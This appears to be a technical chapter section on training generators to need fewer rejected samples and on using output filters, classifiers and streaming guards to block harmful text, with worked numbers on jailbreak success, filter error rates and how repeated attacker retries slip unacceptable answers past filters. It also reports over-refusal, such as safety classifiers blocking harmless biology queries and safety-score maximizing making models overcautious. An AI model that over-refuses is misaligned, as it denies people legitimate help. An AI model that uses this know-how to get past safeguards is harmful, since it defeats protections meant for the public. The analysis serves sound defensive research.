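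## Training the model so that fewer outputs fail

Developers can reduce the compute spent on failed outputs by training the generator to produce acceptable outputs more often. The training is done once, and each later request needs fewer draws, perhaps only one.

### Distilling best-of-n into the weights

Best-of-n distillation trains a model to write in one draw the kind of answer that best-of-n would have selected. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, begin by working out how often best-of-n releases each answer. If all scores differ and no single answer is likely to come up twice, best-of-n multiplies the generator's probability of writing an answer by about

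n × q^(n−1)

where q is the share of the generator's answers to the same prompt that score lower. With n = 8, the median answer becomes 8 × 0.5^7 = 0.06 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile 3.8 times as likely, and the very best answer 8 times as likely. This target depends only on how answers rank, so it doesn't matter that reward scales differ between prompts.

The simplest way to approach the target is to run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winners. The model then learns to cover everything best-of-n releases, but it may also keep writing answers that best-of-n would rarely release. Another method penalizes the model for those answers, which can narrow its output to a few kinds of text. Sessa and colleagues combine the two objectives with equal weight. On a summarization task, the combination came close to the target by both measures, while each objective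 alone did well on only one.

Finding the best of n answers takes many samples when n is large, so training proceeds in rounds with n = 2. If the model learned to imitate best-of-2 exactly in each round, it would match best-of-4 from the original model after two rounds, best-of-8 after three, and best-of-1,024 after ten. In the practical version, the model writes one answer to each training prompt, and a slowly updated copy of it writes two. The model learns to imitate the better of those two and is penalized if its own answer scores below both. Each training step therefore needs only three answers per prompt.

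On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, this method achieved higher rewards for the same amount of change to the model than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four settings. Google used it to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues warn that if n is too large, the model eventually exploits errors in the reward model.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) compared a similar distillation method with real best-of-n, which still scored higher. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100, and scored the summaries with a larger reward model that was not used in training. In one example, the original model's summary scored 3.08, standard reinforcement learning reached 4.59, distillation 6.79 and real best-of-100 9.18. Distillation closed about 61% of the gap in that example, with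 a hundredth of the generation compute. Distillation also came second to real best-of-n on average, but it clearly beat standard reinforcement learning only at low sampling temperatures.

Preparing for this method can take little compute. Amini and colleagues sample a set of answers to every training prompt in advance to estimate how each answer ranks, and a larger n doesn't require a larger set. In a test with a small movie-review generator, sampling 32 answers per prompt took ten minutes on one A100 and gave results competitive with those from larger sets. Fine-tuning only on best-of-n winners worked poorly in that test.

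### What distillation can't fix

A model distilled perfectly from best-of-n fails as often as best-of-n does. If the filter makes no errors and each draw from the original model is acceptable with probability p, best-of-8 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, so the same share of the distilled model's outputs is acceptable. The mean number of draws in this illustration assumes a system that keeps drawing until an output passes.

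| Acceptable share p before training | Acceptable share after | Mean draws before | Mean draws after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 100 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 125 |

On a prompt with p = 0.01, a single draw from the trained model is still unacceptable 92% of the time. Training greatly reduces the compute needed for filtering on such prompts, but the filter remains necessary.

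Distillation also copies the filter's mistakes. The earlier filter passes 95% of acceptable outputs and 2% of unacceptable ones. With p = 0.01 again, its acceptance rate is 2.93%, so best-of-8 finds a passing output 1 − 0.9707^8 = 21% of the time. Only 32% of passing outputs are acceptable. A model that copies this system exactly therefore produces an acceptable output that passes the filter about 7% of the time and an unacceptable one that passes about 14% of the time.

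If the operator then applies the same filter to the trained model's outputs, precision is still 32%. The share of acceptable outputs has risen sevenfold, but the filter's false acceptance rate has risen from 2% to 15%, because training also favored the bad outputs that the filter accepts. Improving precision requires a training signal that doesn't share the filter's errors, such as human ratings or a separately trained judge.

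### Training for the filter that will be used

Distillation trains a model to do well without a filter. If the operator keeps the filter, a different generator may work best, because best-of-n has little to choose from when its samples are near-copies of one good answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained to work with best-of-n learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and that this variety becomes more valuable as n grows.

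Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, make the general case for training with the deployment rule in mind. They prove that for any such rule, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best generator if the developer first transforms the reward in the right way. Their practical method has three steps:

1. For each training prompt, the original model writes 100 answers, and the system replaces a new answer's raw score with u, the share of those answers that it beats.
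2. The system transforms u to suit the rule. For best-of-4, they use e^(10u).
3. The model trains on the transformed reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

With e^(10u), moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the very top adds 1.75 times as much reward as moving it from the median to the 90th percentile. That makes sense when users see only the best of four answers. Against attackers who ask repeatedly and keep the worst answer, the formula used is −e^(−10u), which gives most weight to avoiding the worst outputs. Moving an answer from the bottom to the 10th percentile then adds more reward than moving it from there to the top.

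Compared with the best existing training methods, this method raised win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization under best-of-4, and by up to 5% on harmlessness when the worst of several answers counted. A larger language model decided which answers won, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

Balashankar and colleagues also tested a form of threshold rejection sampling called "rewind-and-repeat". It draws answers until one reaches the 85th percentile of the original model's rewards for that prompt, or until it has made 32 draws. About 15% of the original model's answers pass, so that model needs an average of (1 − 0.85^32)/0.15 ≈ 6.6 draws and reaches the limit without a pass on about 0.6% of requests. In a hypothetical case where training doubled the acceptance rate to 30%, the average would fall to 3.3 draws.

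They report that models trained with exponential transformations again did better than those trained with the other methods on the helpfulness data. They plot both the win rate under this rule and the number of draws needed, but don't state the size of either gain. The improvements of 3% to 8% come from the best-of-n and worst-of-n tests and may not carry over to a threshold rule. Because the threshold is a percentile, this rule also needs the final safety check described earlier.

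Ranking answers against 100 samples took about 29% of the total compute. The models trained for 80 passes over the data, and a training pass takes about three times the compute of scoring alone, so the ranking step's share was 100/(100 + 240). The ranking is also imprecise. With 100 samples, the error bound from Balashankar and colleagues guarantees only that every estimated percentile is within about 14 points of the true one, with 95% confidence.

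*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) applies a threshold to individual reasoning steps. The method sets the threshold before the final training stage to produce a chosen rejection rate, then keeps it fixed so that the generator trains under the same rule that applies in deployment. If every attempt at a step fails, the system keeps the highest-scoring one instead of abstaining.

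### An early comparison of training and filtering

Welbl and colleagues (2021) compared filtering a model's outputs with filtering its training data, and then combined the two. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on web documents, and trained other versions after removing documents that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, scored above a limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. The output filter was the one described earlier, with a threshold of 0.01 and at most four draws.

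The measure was again whether at least one of 25 short continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic. This time it was applied to every treatment, with Perspective API as the judge. The last column below, calculated from the reported results, shows the toxicity rate per continuation if every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic one. Because prompts differ, the true average rates are probably higher.

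| Treatment | Chance of at least one toxic output in 25 (measured) | Implied rate per output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 7.8% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.41 | 2.1% |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.3% |

The output filter did better than the strictest data filter, though it used up to four times as much generation. Data filtering cut the implied rate to about 27% of its original value. The same proportional cut to the output filter's 1.5% would give 0.4%, which is close to the 0.3% for the two methods combined, so each seems to have removed toxic text that the other missed.

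Data filtering made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest limit, it did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage on the LAMBADA test fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. People rating its continuations noticed little difference in grammar or coherence, so an operator who checked only sample outputs could have missed the decline.

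Data filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened its predictions most for that text. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, which the model already predicted better. Welbl and colleagues attribute these differences to toxicity classifiers, which wrongly flag text about and by marginalized groups more often, so too much of it is filtered out.

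The same errors affected the measurements. After the strongest treatments, people judged most of the continuations with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Among outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay". If a model were trained further against such a classifier, most of the text it stopped producing could be harmless text about gay people.

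These numbers come from a small 2021 model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence of how toxic a current model would be. Any method that trains on a biased classifier's judgments can pass that bias to the model.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose each candidate costs $0.01, and a $50,000 training run lets one draw replace best-of-8. Each request then costs $0.01 instead of $0.08, so the training pays for itself after 50,000/0.07 = 714,286 requests. A service with 10,000 requests a day would recover the cost in about 71 days, and one with a million a day in about 17 hours.

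If a training run costs T and lets a single sample replace best-of-n, with each candidate costing c, it breaks even after T/((n − 1)c) requests. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for a different kind of generator, one trained to produce in a single step a sample that normally takes N small steps. That formula divides the extra training cost by N − 1.

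Comparing training with plain best-of-8 overstates the benefit of training, because an operator could already save money by stopping at the first output that passes. The next illustration instead applies the perfect distillation from the earlier table to a system that samples until an output passes an error-free filter.

| Acceptance rate before training | Mean draws before | Mean draws after | Requests to break even |
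|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 45 million |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 million |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.76 | 610,000 |

If most candidates already pass, training takes a very long time to save as much compute as it used. Training is most useful when the acceptance rate is low, but not so low that the trained model still fails nearly every time.

The calculation also assumes that the standard for acceptable outputs stays the same. An operator can change a filter's threshold or replace its classifier without retraining the generator, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) lists this flexibility as an advantage of methods applied at the time of use. An operator who revises the safety policy every three months and retrains each time would spend $200,000 a year and need about 2.9 million requests a year to break even.

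Replacing best-of-8 with a single unscored draw also removes the option to abstain. Running the classifier once on that draw restores the option and adds only about 2% to the cost of an answer at the earlier Opus and Haiku prices. The operator then has to measure the filter's error rates again, as with any change of generator.

The largest omission may be training's effect on other outputs. Training changes the weights behind every answer, including answers to ordinary requests that never needed filtering, whereas a filter changes only the answers that pass through it. The penalty for moving away from the original model is meant to limit this effect. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified type of model, the penalty has the same effect as continuing to train on the original task alongside the new one. The operator has to test a real model on ordinary tasks, dialects and topics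 before and after training, and include the cost of those tests in the $50,000.

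## Using output filters as a safety measure

The argument for relying on reward-filtered sampling to keep harmful text from users has four premises:

1. On the prompts that matter for safety, the generator produces acceptable outputs often enough.
2. The filter's errors are small compared with that rate.
3. Users can bear the delay.
4. Abstaining is tolerable when no candidate passes.

If all four premises are true, users get an acceptable answer or no answer, and a cap limits the compute used. The premises are plausible for ordinary requests. But the prompts that matter most for safety come from people trying to get harmful output from the generator, and for those prompts there is a serious objection to each premise.

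### When the generator rarely produces a safe answer

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report evidence against the first premise in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*. They tested open models that reason in steps about text and images. On jailbreak prompts, they drew up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step and kept the one that a safety model scored highest. For all three models in this test, even the best of 20 scored below the safety threshold. If 5% of candidates passed, 20 draws would include at least one pass 64% of the time, so the acceptance rate was probably below 5% on many of these prompts. In the SAFFRON-1 tests described earlier, a jailbreak succeeded about a third of the time even when the search kept 64 candidates at each step.

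Safe continuations must have a non-negligible probability on some prompts under attack, although Ghosal and colleagues conclude that they have almost none. In their main tests, they drew three responses per prompt and counted an attack as successful if any of the three was harmful. Attacks on R1-Onevision, one of the three generators, succeeded on 69% of prompts from the same benchmark, so all three responses were safe on the other 31%. If every prompt were equally hard, 68% of responses would have to be safe, since 0.68³ = 0.31. More likely, the model nearly always responded safely to some prompts and almost never to others.

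One reply to the objection is that a refusal is also an acceptable output. If the generator refuses in a share ρ of draws, p is at least ρ, and the acceptance rate is at least ρ times the share of refusals that the filter passes. If the earlier filter, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.02, screens responses to a harmful request that the generator refuses 20% of the time and otherwise answers harmfully, the acceptance rate is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.206. The system then needs 4.9 draws on average, and 0.19/0.206 = 92% of accepted outputs are refusals. With the same filter at p = 0.01, the system needed 34 draws and the precision was 32%.

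Counting refusals as acceptable makes the system less useful on legitimate questions that sound dangerous. Suppose that on such a question, 5% of draws are useful answers that pass and 20% are refusals that pass. The system needs 1/0.25 = 4 draws on average, and the first output to pass is a refusal 0.20/0.25 = 80% of the time. If only useful answers counted, the system would need 1/0.05 = 20 draws on average, but the user would get an answer. A filter that scores only safety can't distinguish useful answers from refusals.

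The floor is also lowest when the system most needs it, because a successful jailbreak makes the generator less likely to refuse. The system can avoid this problem by drawing one candidate, checking it and sending its own fixed refusal message if the candidate fails. This works even if the generator never refuses, so safety doesn't depend on the first premise. Further draws only improve the chance of a useful answer.

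Ghosal and colleagues propose another solution, changing what the generator responds to instead of drawing more samples from it. Their method, SafeThink, checks each reasoning step with a safety classifier. If the score is below the threshold, it discards the step, adds the words "Wait, think safely" and draws new candidates. With those words added, two candidates were enough to reach the threshold in the test where 20 ordinary draws had failed. On average, the attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on a visual math test stayed almost the same (63.5%). The average response time across five generators rose from about 7.6 to 7.9 seconds. Intervening only in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough.

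These results may overstate the protection against a determined attacker. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks they tested on. The attacks in those benchmarks are also older than SafeThink, so they weren't designed to defeat it.

### Whether a passing score is enough

A system that releases the first candidate that passes the filter might release one that barely reaches the threshold, when more draws would have found a safer one. Ghosal and colleagues found little benefit in searching for a safer candidate. GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses above their threshold to be safe, and that share barely rose at higher scores. They argue that maximizing the safety score mostly makes a model overcautious on harmless requests.

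This supports using threshold rejection sampling rather than best-of-n on a safety score, since the extra draws add little safety. It is weaker support for relying on the threshold alone, because GPT-4 still judged about one in ten passing responses unsafe. A stricter threshold would not have removed many of these, since they also scored well. The earlier precision formula implies that the unsafe share would be higher on prompts where safe responses are rarer. Even 90% precision is far too low where a harmful output could do serious damage.

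### Ordinary and adversarial traffic

The second premise can hold for a service's traffic as a whole but fail on the prompts that attackers send. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 412 of them from attackers. On ordinary requests, every draw is acceptable, but the filter wrongly flags 0.01% of draws. On attackers' requests, only 1% of draws are acceptable, and the filter again has t = 0.95 and f = 0.02, so it passes 2.93% of draws. The filter then flags about 100 first draws on ordinary requests and 400 on attackers' requests, which together make up 0.05% of all first draws.

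Flagged requests have a much lower acceptance rate than the average request. Each of the 400 flagged requests from attackers needs another 1/0.0293 = 34.1 draws on average before one passes, or about 13,650 in all. An operator who saw only this 0.05% might expect retries to add about 500 draws, by assuming that almost every flagged request passes on its second draw.

| After a flag, the system (illustration) | Extra draws per million requests | Unacceptable answers released |
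|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | 0 | 8 |
| Draws up to four candidates in total | 1,265 | 31 |
| Draws until one passes | 13,750 | 278 |

The last column follows from the filter's error rates. With one draw per attacker request, the filter releases 412 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 8 unacceptable answers. With up to four draws, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9707^4 = 11.2%, and 67.6% of passing outputs are unacceptable, so the filter releases 412 × 0.112 × 0.676 = 31 unacceptable answers. With no cap, every attacker gets an answer, and 412 × 0.676 = 278 of those answers are unacceptable.

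Unlimited retries add only 1.4% to the number of draws, but they release 34 times as many unacceptable answers as refusing at once. These answers are a much stronger objection to unlimited retries than the extra compute. A fixed cap reduces the harm, but a cap of four still releases almost four times as many unacceptable answers as refusing at once.

The second premise therefore matters mainly for systems that retry. If a system refuses at the first flag, the chance that it releases an unacceptable answer is f(1 − p), which can't exceed f however rare acceptable outputs are. If it keeps sampling until an output passes, that chance is one minus the precision, which approaches 100% as p approaches zero. When acceptable outputs are rare, a filter with a 2% false acceptance rate may therefore be good enough for a system that refuses but nearly useless for one that retries.

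In return, retries give an answer to the 100 ordinary users whose first draw the filter wrongly flagged. Even this benefit assumes that false alarms occur at random across draws. If the prompt's wording or topic causes them, the second draw will probably fail too. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* recommends retrying on a different model because resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal.

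### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports the inference cost of filters that stop an answer without sampling another. One classifier checks users' inputs and another checks the model's outputs. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high.

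In an automated test on chemical weapons, the system with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the cost of inference by 23.7%, whereas drawing a second complete answer to every request would roughly double the output cost. They also raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a service with a million requests a day, that increase would mean 3,800 more refusals daily, many of which could be false alarms.

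Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute required in stages. They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the conversation, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they then looked for ways to run the exchange classifier less often.

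| System (measured) | Classifier compute, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade runs a small classifier on all traffic and a larger one on the roughly 10% that the small one flags. A flag from the small classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the small classifier can use little compute and be oversensitive. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of that, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

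The final system therefore replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The larger classifier uses most of the remaining compute, although a newer version had already reduced its use from 150 to about 50 on the table's scale. In a trial on production traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, which implies compute use of about 50 × 0.055 = 2.75, close to the reported 3.5. The system refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the larger classifier.

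The 3.5% figure is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not the generator's. If the older system added 23.7% to inference compute, as Sharma and colleagues measured for theirs, the new one would add about 0.035 × 23.7% = 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different classifiers and generators.

The fall in refusals is also only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, when the final system is compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older one. They make the fall look larger by comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

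To measure how much harmful text gets through, which the refusal rate doesn't show, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one such vulnerability, which didn't work on all eight questions. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Experts outside the paid program, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked on all the questions.

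### Guards that score every token

Checking answers before users see them causes most of the delay in the third premise. At 50 tokens a second, a filter that needs a complete 500-token answer makes every user wait 10 seconds for the first word. Retries hardly affect the average wait. If 0.05% of requests need a second draw, they add 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005 seconds.

A streaming guard scores the answer while the user reads it, which avoids most of the delay of checking the whole answer first. But if the guard stops an answer, the user has already seen the beginning, so the system can't replace it unnoticed. Streaming therefore works better for a system that stops or refuses than for one that samples a new answer.

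*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters. After each token, the guard estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It stops the response if that probability is at least 0.975 for one token or at least 0.70 for two tokens in a row, and it can't reverse that decision. On one H100 with 64 responses in progress, the guard takes 23.7 milliseconds to score one token from each response, which is 0.37 milliseconds per token.

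The guard scores each token while the generator writes the next, so it slows the answer only if scoring a token takes longer than generating one. At 50 tokens a second, the generator takes 20 milliseconds per token. If the guard takes 23.7 milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take 11.9 seconds instead of 10, but the user could start reading almost immediately.

Lenin and colleagues measured these error rates on six English benchmarks with 12,347 responses:

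| Benchmark | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| XSTest-Response | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.0% | 7.9% |
| BeaverTails | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| All six combined | 14.3% | 19.5% |

The combined rates give t = 0.857 and f = 0.195. If an operator used this guard as a filter and the rates stayed the same on every prompt, 99.8% of the outputs that passed would be acceptable at p = 0.99, but only 33% at p = 0.1 and 4% at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a system would release an unsafe answer 19% of the time with a single draw and 57% of the time with up to four draws.

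These benchmarks contain many borderline responses, so the guard would probably flag much less than 14.3% of the safe answers in ordinary traffic. Lenin and colleagues also reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of the guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks. Even so, a guard that misses nearly a third of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest can't be the only protection against serious harm.

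A streaming guard can also learn to base its decision on the prompt instead of the answer. In the first round of training data for HaloGuard 2.0, 98% of unsafe responses were unsafe from the first token, so training did little to make the guard use later tokens. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

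When a guard model wrongly flags a response because of its prompt, retries can't fix the error because every candidate answers the same prompt. Further training on paired answers made the guard's judgments depend more on the response. Lenin and colleagues then averaged the weights of the old and new versions, which improved overall benchmark results but lost some of the new version's ability to detect answers that turn harmful partway through. In an earlier round, the averaged version caught 47.6% of these answers, compared with 72.6% for the newly trained version alone.

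Even when a streaming guard works, the user sees any harmful tokens that appear before it stops the answer. Implementation errors can expose more, as in one test of the original Constitutional Classifiers, where participants could receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. For the most severe risks, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short buffer of text. At 50 tokens a second, a 50-token buffer delays the first word by one second and gives the guard that long to react.

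Operators can add a guard that checks the prompt before the generator starts. The companion input guard, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of safe ones. If the two guards' errors were independent, both would miss 0.095 × 0.195 = 1.9% of harmful exchanges, but at least one would flag 1 − 0.957 × 0.857 = 18% of safe exchanges in tests this difficult. The guards share written rules, so their errors may well coincide. Lenin and colleagues run weekly attacks against the two guards together but leave a joint evaluation on shared tests to future work.

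### Refusing, switching models or retrying

The main objection to the fourth premise is that refusals also affect people with legitimate questions. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. The company expected many false alarms but preferred them to delaying the model or risking that it would help with a biological weapon.

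Anthropic responds to this objection by switching models. When a classifier fires, Fable 5 users get an answer from Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In an August 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now usually stay with Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

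Switching to a less capable model for the second answer changes the earlier comparison between the value V of an acceptable answer and the loss L from an unacceptable one. The less capable model can still answer most everyday questions, so legitimate users keep much of V. If the filter wrongly accepts an unacceptable answer from this model, that answer should be less useful to an attacker, so L is smaller, whereas drawing again from the original model leaves L unchanged.

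When a model refuses a request made through Anthropic's API, the developer receives the refusal by default but can opt in to an automatic retry on another model. The developer can accept Anthropic's choice of model for each type of risk or list up to three alternatives. Each alternative must differ from the model that refused, so this mechanism can't draw another sample from the same model. Anthropic recommends no alternative for some types of risk, and then the refusal stands. After a switch, later requests in the conversation usually go straight to the second model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the first model would probably refuse again.

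OpenAI's practice has varied between models. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described a system that sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead pauses the response for another check, then either continues or withholds it. Users may see an option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI says this check won't switch models without telling them. Classifiers on the activations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra can also stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals and classifiers with offline detection.

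OpenAI's API may return an error when a request looks like suspicious cyber activity, sometimes partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions no automatic retry. OpenAI doesn't say in its GPT-5.6 help page whether the system ever draws a second answer from the same model before withholding the first. Both companies describe refusing, stopping, checking again or switching models, but neither describes drawing repeatedly from the same model until an answer passes.

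Attackers can still send the same request again. In the earlier illustration, each attempt has a 0.02 × 0.99 = 1.98% chance of producing an unacceptable answer that passes, so 100 attempts have a 1 − 0.9802^100 = 86% chance of producing at least one. A cap on the system's own draws doesn't limit these retries, so the operator also has to track repeated attempts by the same user. OpenAI may run additional checks on every request from an account with many risky ones, and it can temporarily suspend API access.

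Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, even when the model has produced no output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to three categories with few false alarms, including biology. At the Opus 5.5 price, a refused prompt of 4,000 tokens costs $0.016, so 100 attempts cost $1.60. That won't stop one determined person, but it might discourage someone making millions of attempts.
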